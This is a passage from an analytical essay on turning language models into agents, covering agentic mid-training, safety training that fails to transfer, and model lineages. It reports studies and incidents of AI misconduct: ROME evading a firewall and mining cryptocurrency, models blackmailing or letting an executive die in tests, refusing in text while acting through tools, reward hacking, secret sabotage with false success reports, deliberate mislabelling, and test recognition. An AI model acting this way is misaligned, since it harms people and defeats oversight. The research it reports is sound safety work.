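Better models explain only part of the rise to 16.1%. For the July tests, the evaluators also used a new agent program, in which a second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was up to $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models tested with it. The gain over Cowork's earlier result therefore reflects the model, the program and the budget.

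Across the two changes of use, the record supports the following list:

| Part | Chat assistant to Claude Code | Claude Code to Cowork |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Changed from a chat window to a terminal | Changed from a terminal to a tab in the desktop app |
| Agent loop | New, and constantly rewritten since | Mostly unchanged, with a virtual machine, deletion protection and document skills added around it |
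| Weights | Unchanged for the prototype. Newer models later replaced Sonnet 3.5. | No new model at launch |
| Training data | Anthropic trained its models to code. Whether it used Claude Code sessions is not public. | Whether Anthropic added office tasks or Cowork sessions is not public. |
| Stated purpose | From conversation to coding, and to learning how people use agents | From coding to office work, and to learning what people use the product for |

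## Training text predictors on records of agents at work

Unlike Anthropic, several Chinese developers have described in detail how they train models as agents. Before post-training, they train a language model to predict large amounts of text in which agents make plans, call tools and react to the results. Some call this agentic continual pre-training and others agentic mid-training. These developers say openly that they want to build an agent, but they use the same next-token loss long used on web pages and books.

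### Making AgentFounder

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, wanted to build a deep research agent, which answers difficult questions by searching the web, reading pages and running code. Developers usually made such agents by post-training a general base model. Su and colleagues thought this left the model too much to learn at once, both how to plan and use tools and how to match expert demonstrations. They added an earlier training stage to teach the basics of planning and tool use.

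AgentFounder-30B started as Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, an Alibaba base model with 30 billion parameters. The model was further trained on about 200 billion tokens, in texts of up to 32,000 tokens, and then on 100 billion tokens of better data, in texts of up to 128,000 tokens, which leaves room for a long run with many tool calls. The last stage was supervised fine-tuning on conversations and agent runs.

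Collecting complete runs on this scale would have been slow and expensive, partly because search services charge fees, so Su and colleagues had language models write much of the text. One of their methods starts with facts from the web, which for Paris included the Louvre's visitor numbers in 2024, a bedbug outbreak in 2023 and the aircraft orders at the 2025 air show. A model turned these into a riddle that never names the city or the year and asks which aircraft buyer placed as many firm orders as options. (The answer is Riyadh Air, with 25 of each.) For questions like this, a model then wrote an analysis and a first tool call, such as a search query.

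Much of the training text that Su and colleagues used contains searches that nobody ran, so it shows only how an agent might begin a task. Only about half of these beginnings were sound. They had another model check whether each one was likely to lead to the facts the task required, which raised the share of sound ones to 82%.

Their other main method reuses real runs, including failed ones left over from earlier post-training:

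1. At each step of a run, a language model writes several alternative thoughts and tool calls.
2. A program shuffles these together with the step that the agent really took.
3. The text lists all the options, states "I will choose option" with the number of the real step, and gives the result that the agent really received.
4. The text ends by calling the decision correct or incorrect, depending on whether the whole run succeeded.

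Su and colleagues wanted the model to learn to choose between options, whereas ordinary training on runs teaches it to copy one sequence. But the verdict comes at the end of the run, so it cannot help the model predict the earlier choices. In a failed run, the loss also rewards the model for predicting the choices that led to the failure. *Youtu-LLM* describes a more cautious method for failed coding runs, which keeps each run up to the first edit or test, inserts an alternative at that point and discards the rest.

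### What the extra stage added

To measure the effect of the new stage, Su and colleagues fine-tuned both the original Qwen3 base model and their own version on the same data. They did this with three different sets of fine-tuning data. BrowseComp asks for facts that take persistent browsing to find, GAIA sets tasks for a general assistant, and Humanity's Last Exam asks expert-level questions in many subjects. Each cell gives the score without the new stage and then with it:

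| Fine-tuning data | BrowseComp (English) | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 26.9% → 31.4% | 67.0% → 72.8% | 23.5% → 30.4% |
| Set B | 28.6% → 39.9% | 71.8% → 72.8% | 27.0% → 31.5% |
| Set C | 24.5% → 38.8% | 68.9% → 71.8% | 27.9% → 28.9% |

All nine scores rose, though some only slightly. The gain on GAIA with set B was one question out of 103. Alibaba's own post-trained version of Qwen3-30B scored 0.5% on BrowseComp with tools, so fine-tuning on agent runs probably contributed more to AgentFounder's 39.9% than the new stage did.

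The comparison also doesn't show why the new stage helped. The original base model did not get another 300 billion tokens of ordinary text, so some of the gain may come from more training or from the facts in the new text. Su and colleagues suggest that the stage helps more with finding information than with questions that need a lot of knowledge. This is true for sets B and C, but with set A the exam score rose more than the BrowseComp score. The returns also diminished quickly. When Su and colleagues varied the amount of new text up to 315 billion tokens, the average score over several tests, with three attempts per question, rose by 8 points, 3.8 of which came from the first 15 billion tokens.

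*Youtu-LLM* offers a similar comparison for a much smaller model. Its makers intended it for agents from the outset and trained it from scratch. They also added tokens for code and mathematics to its vocabulary. Pre-training began mostly with web pages and encyclopedias, moved on to science and code, and ended with a stage in which about 60% of the text showed agents at work. Records of agents made up about 200 billion of the nearly 11 trillion tokens.

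The team then gave the same post-training to two versions of the model, one with the agentic stage and one without it. The version with the stage fixed 17.7% of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 12.4% for the other. It also scored 1.5 to 2.8 points higher on four other agent tests, but lower on a test of calling tools correctly (58.0% compared with 59.3%). The stage seems to have helped most with long tasks in which the model has to explore, edit and test, and hardly at all with the form of a single tool call.

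### ROME and its behavioural records

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, another agent model built from Qwen3. Its makers use "instance" to mean a task together with the software environment it needs and tests that check the result. A "trajectory" is the record of an agent working on that task, including its tool calls, file changes, what the environment returned and sometimes the agent's reasoning.

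ROME first trained on about 500 billion tokens of programming tasks and general text. Many of the tasks came from GitHub, where a report of a problem often links to the change that fixed it. ROME then trained on about 300 billion tokens of trajectories, which are records of stronger models working in simulated file systems and online shops. These models included Claude and a Qwen3 coding model with 480 billion parameters. Some trajectories contained failures that the agent later corrected. ROME therefore learned partly by predicting text from models that other developers had already turned into agents.

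ROME's makers call the second stage the "emergence of agentic solver" and say they hope it will develop "the ability to form intentions, maintain goals over time". After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, ROME fixed 57.4% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, but completing a task does not show that a model has intentions.

ROME's makers wanted an agent, but knowing this would not have let anyone predict everything it did. During reinforcement learning, a firewall reported suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team compared the times with its logs and found that the model's tool calls had caused the traffic. The model had opened a connection that let an outside computer get past the firewall, and had used some of the processors to mine cryptocurrency. The makers did not want either action, no prompt had asked for them, and they did not help with the assigned tasks.

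### The same loss for a novel and a task record

Suppose a novel contains the words "She put the letter in the drawer and turned the", and the next word is "key". If the model gave "key" a probability of 0.6, the loss at that position is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51.

Now suppose the text is a record of an agent trying to find out why a program gets dates wrong. The record states the task and then a command that runs the program's tests. The result follows: the test expected 29 February and got 1 March. The next line begins with the word "Command" and a colon, and the model has to predict what comes after it. For simplicity, assume that the name of each command is one token:

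| Possible next token | Model's probability | Loss if the record continues this way | Effect if an agent loop runs the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cat` | 0.60 | 0.51 | Displays the file that handles dates |
| `grep` | 0.30 | 1.20 | Searches the files for a piece of text |
| `rm` | 0.01 | 4.61 | Deletes a file |

In the record, the agent displayed the file with `cat`, so the loss is again 0.51. Gradient descent makes `cat` slightly more probable after a result like this one. If someone later connects the model to an agent loop, the token it predicts at this position will determine its next action, so it will open the file slightly more often in such a situation.

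This is not true of every token in the record. The formula also scores the model on predicting what the program will print when the test runs, although an agent loop would supply the real result. Developers who want to train only the choices can leave the other tokens out of the score. *Let It Flow* describes a version of this for ROME's later fine-tuning, in which steps that caused a tool error are left out. The formula for each remaining token stays the same, but the selection of tokens gives some indication of what the developers want.

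In both examples the model predicts what somebody does next, since turning the key is an action too. Someone who accepts the simulator view could therefore say the examples are less different than they look. This similarity helps to explain how PaLM could control a player in a text game without any training on agent records. But the makers chose the task record because it resembles the text the model will later be given in an agent loop, where a program can carry out the model's next line.

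A developer who wanted a model to write novels could therefore use the same loss formula as one who wanted a model to repair software. We could tell their purposes apart only by looking at their data or reading what they wrote about their aims. *Youtu-LLM* still correctly calls the pre-trained model a "probabilistic next-token predictor", although its developers had planned all of pre-training around agents.

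### Redirected abilities and new ones

Whether these cases count as exaptation depends on whether later training mostly uses abilities the model learned by predicting ordinary text or mostly creates new ones for the model's present use.

Much of the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning draws on abilities models already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with dozens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read a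 base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in one test, and found at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of the problems.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to reproduce the effect of reasoning training without changing the base model's weights. They identified a few types of reasoning step, such as checking a result, and for each type found a change to the base model's internal activity that produces it. A model that already had the training determined when to apply each change. For models trained only by reinforcement learning, this closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and the trained one. In one case, a base model's score on school mathematics rose from 69.5% to 95.5%, compared with 97.2% for the trained model.

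The method closed only 11% of the gap for distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's answers. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation adds new ones. They acknowledge that their method may have missed the right changes for the distilled models, and they tested only mathematics. But Yue and colleagues also found that a distilled model solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given.

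*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports a case even closer to exaptation. It identifies a pattern of activity in a base model that, when strengthened, makes the reasoning version go back and reconsider a step but does not have this effect in the base model. The pattern existed before the reasoning training, probably representing something more abstract, and the training gave it a new use.

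Agents may be different, because they can use one result to decide what to look for next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model with a search tool on questions that require two searches in sequence. Out of 100 test questions, the trained model solved five that the starting model had failed in all 64 attempts, and lost one that the starting model could solve. These numbers are small, and on mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, the trained model gained three and lost three, so changes of about this size can occur by chance. The starting model had also already learned to follow instructions. Zhai and colleagues explain the gain as a shift towards strategies the model already had, mainly in how it used what it found.

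Continual pre-training on agent records looks more like distillation, at least when stronger models write the records, as they did for ROME. *Youtu-LLM*'s results on SWE-bench Verified fit this. The model trained with the agentic stage led the version without it by 5.3 points when each had one attempt per problem, and by 7.2 points when each had eight. If the stage had only made existing abilities more reliable, the lead would probably have shrunk with more attempts. But eight attempts are too few to show that the version without the stage could never have solved the same problems.

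"Exaptation" describes particular abilities better than whole models. AgentFounder's language ability and much of its knowledge came from a general base model and are now used in a research agent. The way it plans searches and chooses tools probably comes much more from training for that use. Youtu-LLM is barely a case of exaptation, because its developers reused a training method from earlier text predictors but trained the model from scratch.

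Redirecting an old ability can still change what an agent does in practice. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right one time in ten, independently. It will complete the task about once in ten billion attempts. If training raises the rate to nine times in ten, it will succeed in about 35% of attempts. The training need not add a new ability at any step, but someone who had watched the model beforehand would reasonably have said that it could not do the task.

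The three projects changed the following:

| Part | AgentFounder | Youtu-LLM | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Changed, from a Qwen3 base model | Trained from scratch | Changed, from a Qwen3 model |
| Training data | About 300 billion tokens added, much of it synthetic text about agents' decisions | Agent records made up about 60% of the last pre-training stage | About 800 billion tokens added, of which 300 billion were agent records |
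| Pre-training formula | Unchanged: next-token prediction | Unchanged: next-token prediction | Unchanged: next-token prediction |
| Program around the model | A ReAct loop with five tools | Existing agent programs | The makers' own agent program |
| Stated purpose | From a general base model to a research agent | Agents from the outset | From a general model to an agent for software and other multi-step work |

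## Safety training made for chat, carried into agents

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and behave honestly. For years they did this mostly with conversations, because most people used the models for chat. By 2025 companies were also selling the models as agents that could send emails and run commands, and nobody could be sure that good conduct learned in chat would hold there.

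### Blackmail in a fictional office

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. In the company's email, the model could read that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals*, explains that the setup left the model two real options, to accept its replacement or to attempt blackmail. In most runs, Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair.

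Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios. Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme scenario, the model could cancel an emergency alert that an executive's life depended on, and most of the models took actions that led to his death.

Anthropic called the emergency scenario "extremely contrived" and said that its experiments forced models to choose between failure and harm, whereas real workplaces usually offer other options. The 96% therefore does not estimate how often Opus 4 would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. But these models normally refuse harmful requests, and in this situation their training did not stop them from taking harmful actions.

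### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A gap between chat and action also appears outside contrived office scenarios. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five openly available models 2,304 prompts they had written about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each harmful request came in three versions. The first was plain chat, the second offered the model tools for actions such as starting a wire transfer or changing a student's grade, and the third offered the same tools but put more pressure on the model. A program checked every tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data or skipping a required approval.

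They wanted to know how often a refusal in chat failed to carry over. If $R$ is the set of harmful requests that a model refused in chat, and $U$ is the set for which it made a forbidden tool call, the measure is

$$\Delta = \frac{|R \cap U|}{|R|}$$

Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat. When it had tools, even without the added pressure, it made a forbidden call for about 150 of those 289 requests, or 52%. The rates for the other four models ranged from 10% to 29%.

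Command R 7B, the model with the lowest figure, seemed safer largely because it seldom acted. It called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every time it did, the call was forbidden.

The comparison is imperfect because the prompts that came with tools also named particular tools to use, so their wording differed too. Safety reminders in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, helped some models much more than others. Compared with neutral instructions, they lowered the rate from 25% to 3% for Google's Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

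Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They identified a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in chat and is associated with refusal. In four of the five models, this pattern was weaker when tools were available. Its strength also helped predict whether a model would make a forbidden call. When a run with a forbidden call was compared with a run without one, both chosen at random, the pattern was weaker in the run with the forbidden call 76 to 86% of the time, depending on the model. But the weaker pattern is only part of the explanation, because most of the models still made the majority of their forbidden calls when the researchers restored the pattern to its strength in chat. Where restoring it helped, the model usually stopped calling tools rather than making a safer call.

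The mismatch can even occur within a single response. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models and found that each sometimes refused a request in its text while carrying it out through a tool call, so someone who read only the text would have thought the safeguards had worked. There were 219 such cases even when the system prompt stressed safety.

### Why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail

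A year after the office tests, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, reported Anthropic's attempt to find out what had gone wrong. They had considered three hypotheses:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless was rewarding this behaviour by accident.
2. The behaviour had spread from other training, such as the training that builds up a model's abilities.
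3. The safety training had gaps, and where it gave no guidance the model returned to patterns it had learned in pre-training.

They now think the third is largely responsible. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, the vast majority of its safety data was ordinary chat without tool use. This had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account for the public, reports that when the company ran a reduced version of its safety training on a smaller model, the rate of misbehaviour in the agent tests fell only slightly and stopped falling early in the run.

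Kutasov and colleagues think that the patterns the model returned to came mostly from science fiction. In their view, the model treated the office emails as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI often go. To test this, they changed the AI's name in a scenario where it could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. It still misbehaved quite often with the name Claude, so the name explains only some of the behaviour.

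The effect of the name makes sense if post-training mainly shapes one character among the many that a model can write, as Marks and colleagues propose. Good conduct would then belong partly to the character called Claude, and a prompt about some other AI would elicit less of it. They also give an example of the model writing as a character from fiction. They wrote the start of Opus 4's private reasoning, a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". Making paperclips is a stock goal in writing about dangerous AI, and it is very hard to see how Claude's post-training could have rewarded it.

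The evidence against the other two hypotheses is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues gave several versions of a small model further reinforcement learning and found that the models' behaviour improved during the run, which would be surprising if the rewards were encouraging blackmail. But they used only exercises aimed at harmlessness, so the result is little evidence about the effects of training for coding or other abilities, and it counts against the first hypothesis more than the second.

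### What reduced the misbehaviour

Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of training on scenarios very similar to the tests. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the AI did not use it. The average rate of misbehaviour over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

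The researchers got much better results by changing how the AI explained itself. They generated new responses with an extra instruction, for example to think carefully about the AI's role and respect human decisions, and removed the instruction before training. The AI still declined the unethical option, but it now discussed its reasons. Training on these responses brought the rate down to about 3%.

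In another dataset, the user, rather than the AI, faced a dilemma: they could achieve something reasonable by breaking a rule or getting around oversight, and the AI gave them advice. The dataset was small, with 3 million tokens, and contained only chat.

| Training added to Sonnet 4 | Size | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with good conduct | 30 million tokens | 15% |
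| Scenarios like the tests, with good conduct and ethical reasoning | 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the patterns that the model returned to. They trained a base model on documents that resembled ordinary pre-training text. Some discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, and others were stories about AIs that behave admirably. In one experiment, a large set of these documents lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. It makes sense that different fiction would help if the model had learned to misbehave from fiction.

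In the original chat exercises, a user typically made a harmful request, with little or no system prompt. In a further experiment, the researchers made the exercises look slightly more like agent work by adding tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts, while leaving the user's message unchanged. The model never needed the tools, yet its scores on the agent tests improved slightly faster than with the original exercises. Because the tool descriptions and system prompts changed together, we can't tell how much the tools contributed.

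### Chat training that did carry over

Training on chat can change how a model acts as an agent. The conversations in the advice dataset did not show an AI taking any action, but training on them changed what the model did with a company's email account. The dataset worked as well as a set of agent scenarios 28 times its size, and the model trained on it did better in a broader assessment of behaviour than the models trained on those scenarios.

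The subject matter may be one reason. In an example conversation from Kutasov and colleagues, the security architect of a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Attackers are moving faster than the staff can authorize a response. Claude declines to name a figure, and suggests allowing immediate automatic action that is easy to reverse and keeping human approval for anything that could seriously disrupt service. This conversation is chat, but like the office test, it is about whether a good goal justifies getting around human control.

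The quality of the answers mattered even more. In the last step of preparing the dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to agree more closely with the constitution. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, not much better than with no extra training. So training in chat format could carry over to agents, but didn't always. Someone who knew only that Anthropic had trained a model's conduct in conversations could not have predicted how it would behave as an agent.

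Training on scenarios close to the test had a different weakness. Anthropic used such scenarios to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then blackmailed almost nobody in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods. Sonnet 4.5's good score on the office test was therefore a poor guide to how it would behave elsewhere.

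### Bad habits from training on tasks

Agents can also learn to misbehave after pre-training. One way is through reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training by cheating, for instance by making a test pass without fixing the program. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of a model it had trained on real coding exercises from Claude's development, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. The model learned to cheat and then misbehaved in other ways, such as sabotaging safety work. Particle.news' *Anthropic Study Ties ‘Reward Hacking’ to Broad Misalignment as China-Linked Group Exploits* reports that training on human feedback improved the model's conduct in chat but left it misaligned in agent and coding tasks.

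This safeguard also worked in chat and failed elsewhere, but the misbehaviour came from training for the new use. Marks and colleagues explain why one kind of bad behaviour spreads to others by asking what sort of character would behave that way. A model that learns to slip security flaws into code also becomes more like someone who would do other malicious things. If the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of bad character, and the wider misbehaviour does not appear.

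Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods, which use advice and stories, would not reduce the risk of a model learning to cheat in exercises that reward cheating.

### What the tests of summer 2026 found

Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in late 2025, has blackmailed anyone in the original test. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other failures in newer models from six developers. They invented workplaces, had an AI auditor play the people in them, and read the transcripts for harmful behaviour.

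In one scenario, the agent worked at an AI company and had objected to an experiment on another model. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the experiment's key data with zeros, so the run finished normally but had no effect, and then reported a routine success. It interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Together, the other eleven models hid an intervention once in 220 runs, though most sometimes intervened openly.

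In another scenario, a startup's founder asked the agent to tidy up financial records in a way that would hide a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Here the models were mostly too obedient. In other runs, the agent made the opposite mistake and sent the founder's private information to outsiders to warn the investors.

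Claude Opus 4.5 had a similar problem in a scenario about a misleading safety claim. After its employer blocked its attempt to write to outside auditors, the model gave a hesitant employee the evidence and helped her word a question about the claim. She posted the question in a chat channel shared with researchers at other AI companies.

The last failure occurred in a labeling task that did not require the model to act as an agent. Lynch and colleagues gave models a transcript in which another AI refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds, and asked them to label whether it had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time. When told that a "compliant" label would be used that way instead, it was wrong 3% of the time.

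The models were protecting refusals of a kind that developers want, so these wrong labels probably have more to do with values that safety training successfully taught than with a lack of safety training for agents. Training on more agent scenarios would not obviously fix the problem.

These figures can't be used to rank the models, because Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models as they went. The tests may also miss failures. When researchers suppressed the internal activity by which Sonnet 4.5 recognizes a test, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%, so some of its apparent improvement may have depended on that recognition.

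Anthropic also found four real incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organizations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told the exercises were simulations without internet access, but a setup error had given them access to the real internet. Anthropic's tests before release had given no indication of misbehaviour this serious. The company found no single cause. One contributor was the models' tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real, which decreased when Anthropic added more training on good conduct to reinforcement learning.

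### Was the blackmail a malfunction?

Whether the blackmail was a malfunction depends on what Opus 4 was for. Most of its safety training was for chat, but *Introducing Claude 4* (Anthropic, 2025) promoted it for coding and "agent workflows". If the makers' intentions determine a product's function, as Baker holds, then Opus 4's function included helping with office tasks without threatening the staff, and the blackmail was a malfunction. Millikan's theory gives the same result, because the makers' intention would give Opus 4 this derived function even if no earlier model had performed it.

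Judged alone, however, the safeguard did not malfunction. Anthropic's training had rewarded refusals in conversation, and Opus 4 still refused in conversation. As an agent it needed another safeguard, just as a house with a smoke alarm in the kitchen needs a second one to detect a fire in the garage. This is more like a flaw in the product's design than a breakdown of one of its parts. Who should be held responsible for such a flaw is a separate question, especially when one company makes the model and another connects it to an email account.

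The Next Web (2026) offers one reading of Anthropic's findings in which the model, if it was still only a text predictor, may not have malfunctioned. The model had learned a pattern from stories about cornered AIs, the test matched that pattern, and a blackmail attempt was the likely continuation. By that standard the threatening email was a good prediction, even though it was a failure for an office assistant and the engineer receives the same threat under either standard.

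### How earlier training lasts

Kutasov and colleagues worked with models that Anthropic had already pre-trained on an enormous mixture of text, so they could not vary that text from the start. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with smaller models. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in what they had read about AI:

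- One read ordinary web text, including what people usually write about AI.
- One read the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed.
- One read ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents in which AIs behave badly.
- One read ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents in which AIs behave well.

They then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of difficult situations, each with one good and one bad option. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to the AI itself. Before post-training, the model trained on ordinary text picked the bad option 45% of the time. Removing discussion of AI from the text lowered this to 31%, adding bad examples raised it to 51%, and adding good examples lowered it to 9%. In situations that the invented documents did not cover, the good examples lowered the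 rate from 40% to 6%.

All four models then received the same post-training, first on more than two million example conversations and then on preferences. Afterwards, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The models differed only in their earlier training text, so the gap must come from that text.

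One result shows that the effects of early training do not simply carry forward. The model trained on extra examples of bad behaviour did worst of the four before post-training, but afterwards it did better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a lot of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training.

These were small models that answered questions with two options, so the experiment does not show how they would act with tools. Their post-training also included little about deception or seeking power, and its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information. Examples that covered deception and power-seeking might have removed more of the difference. But Claude 4's safety training had a comparable gap, and Kutasov and colleagues found a similar lasting effect in their own, more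 realistic models. Versions trained on the constitution and then on examples of good conduct kept their advantage throughout reinforcement learning.

A system's origin can therefore still affect its behaviour after its function has changed. Opus 4 was for agent work on any theory that defines function by the makers' intentions, yet its behaviour in the fictional office seems to have depended on stories in the text it was trained to predict. This supports using a model's history as evidence about its behaviour, which is the softer form of the argument from design intent. But the history did not favour the usual conclusion, because learning to predict text that contained so many scheming AIs seems to have made Opus 4 more likely to behave like one.

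Anthropic changed the use of its models before it changed much of their safety training:

| Part | Change of use, up to Claude 4 | Anthropic's later response |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Extended from conversation to coding and agent work | Unchanged |
| Program around the model | Tools let the model act, for example by sending email in the tests | Unchanged as far as the office test is concerned |
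| Weights | Changed with each new model | Changed with each new model |
| Safety training | Mostly unchanged: conversations without tools | Changed: advice on dilemmas, explanations of good conduct, and more varied exercises, some with unused tools |
| Text about AI | Stories about dangerous AI remained in the pre-training data | Added documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI |

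## Whose purpose counts when many makers alter one model

Anthropic makes both Claude and Claude Code, so anyone who wants to know what they are for can at least look to one company. Openly available models often have no single maker. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can retrain the model and publish their own versions, which others can retrain in turn. After several rounds, many people have worked on the same weights, perhaps with different uses in mind.

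### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the largest public collection of such models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) gathered the metadata of all 1.86 million models on the site and used it to reconstruct family trees. A model's metadata is a short structured record that can include its task, languages and licence. It also names the model's parent if the uploader logged it.

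One of the trees starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, which has 146 descendants over five generations. Five of its 18 children were fine-tuned versions, and the other 13 were quantizations, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. Only two, both fine-tuned, had children of their own. Elsewhere on the site, some lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations.

Laufer and colleagues treated the metadata as a kind of DNA and measured how much of it changed from parent to child. For a trait such as language, they took the labels that at least one of the two models has and worked out what share of them the models do not have in common. If $A$ is the parent's set of labels and $B$ is the child's, the mutation is

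$$\frac{|A \cup B| - |A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

For example, if a parent supports English, French and German and its child supports English, French and Spanish, they share two of four languages, so the mutation is one half. A model has only one task label, so the mutation for tasks is always 0 or 1. Its average is the share of parent-child pairs with different tasks, which was 23%.

The changes mostly went in the same direction. Laufer and colleagues counted how often models changed from each task to each of the others, then looked for the single ordering of tasks that fit the most changes. The best one they found fits 95% of them. If the changes had been random, an ordering would have fit only about half. The ordering starts with tasks such as filling in missing words, continues through translation, text generation and summarization, and ends with classification and reinforcement learning.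 Laufer and colleagues suggest, only as a hypothesis, that this resembles the stages in which developers build models.

They also found that two models with the same parent usually resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern, so people who alter the same model must tend to change it in similar ways. This looks like function drift on a large scale, since thousands of people, most of whom never consulted each other, moved the labels in the same direction.

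However, someone can change a task label without changing what the model can do. A language model labelled for text generation could often sort messages into categories before anyone relabelled it as a classifier, so the 23% may overstate how often abilities changed. It also misses many changes of use. A base model, a chat assistant and a coding agent could all have the label "text generation", so most of the repurposing that turned text predictors into agents would not show up in this count. The trees are also incomplete because they include only logged relationships.

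### What reaches the user

Makers on Hugging Face can describe a model's uses and limits in its model card. When a derived model and its parent both have cards, the parent's is on average about twice as long, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. A few very long cards probably account for much of this, since the median card on the site has only 2,073 characters. The cards of about 30% of derived models contain the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", and Laufer and colleagues think these words come from fine-tuning software.

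If a function depends on a purpose that designers pass on to users, as in the ICE theory, thin documentation weakens the claim that the first maker's purpose still determines the model's function. Someone who downloads a fifth-generation descendant of Granite may never have read anything IBM wrote about the original. The evidence for this is indirect, because a short card can still state a purpose clearly, and a careful user can follow the links back to the original. Thin documentation also weakens the claim that the latest maker's purpose has replaced the first, because if an automatically generated card leaves out what the model is for, the latest maker has not passed on a purpose either, and users have to work out a use for themselves.

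Licences are better evidence than card length, because the first maker can use a licence to try explicitly to control later uses. The licence for Google's Gemma models forbids certain uses, such as sexual chatbots, and requires anyone who passes on a Gemma model or a derivative to include the same terms. Yet when a model made directly from a Gemma model has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has these conditions. Laufer and colleagues point out that such changes may violate the original terms. Google's restrictions could then still legally bind the later makers without people who download the model knowing about them.

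Having many makers also causes difficulties for theories that don't require anyone to pass on a purpose. In Baker's theory, a thing's purpose depends on the intentions of its designer or producer, which seems to give priority to whoever made the latest version. But someone who quantizes a medical chatbot to run on a laptop probably hasn't thought about medicine. They just want the smaller model to do whatever the larger one did, so their intention refers back to an earlier maker's.

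On Millikan's theory, if people keep copying a model because earlier copies were good starting points for fine-tuning, then being a starting point is one of its functions. This would apply to FLUX.1-dev, an image model with more direct derivatives than any other model on the site. The purpose of such a model would then include being adapted for purposes that its first maker had not thought of.

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

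The European Union's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on systems for certain uses, so regulators must decide whose account of a system's use counts. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's definitions, defines the central term, "intended purpose", as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider is whoever develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under their own name.

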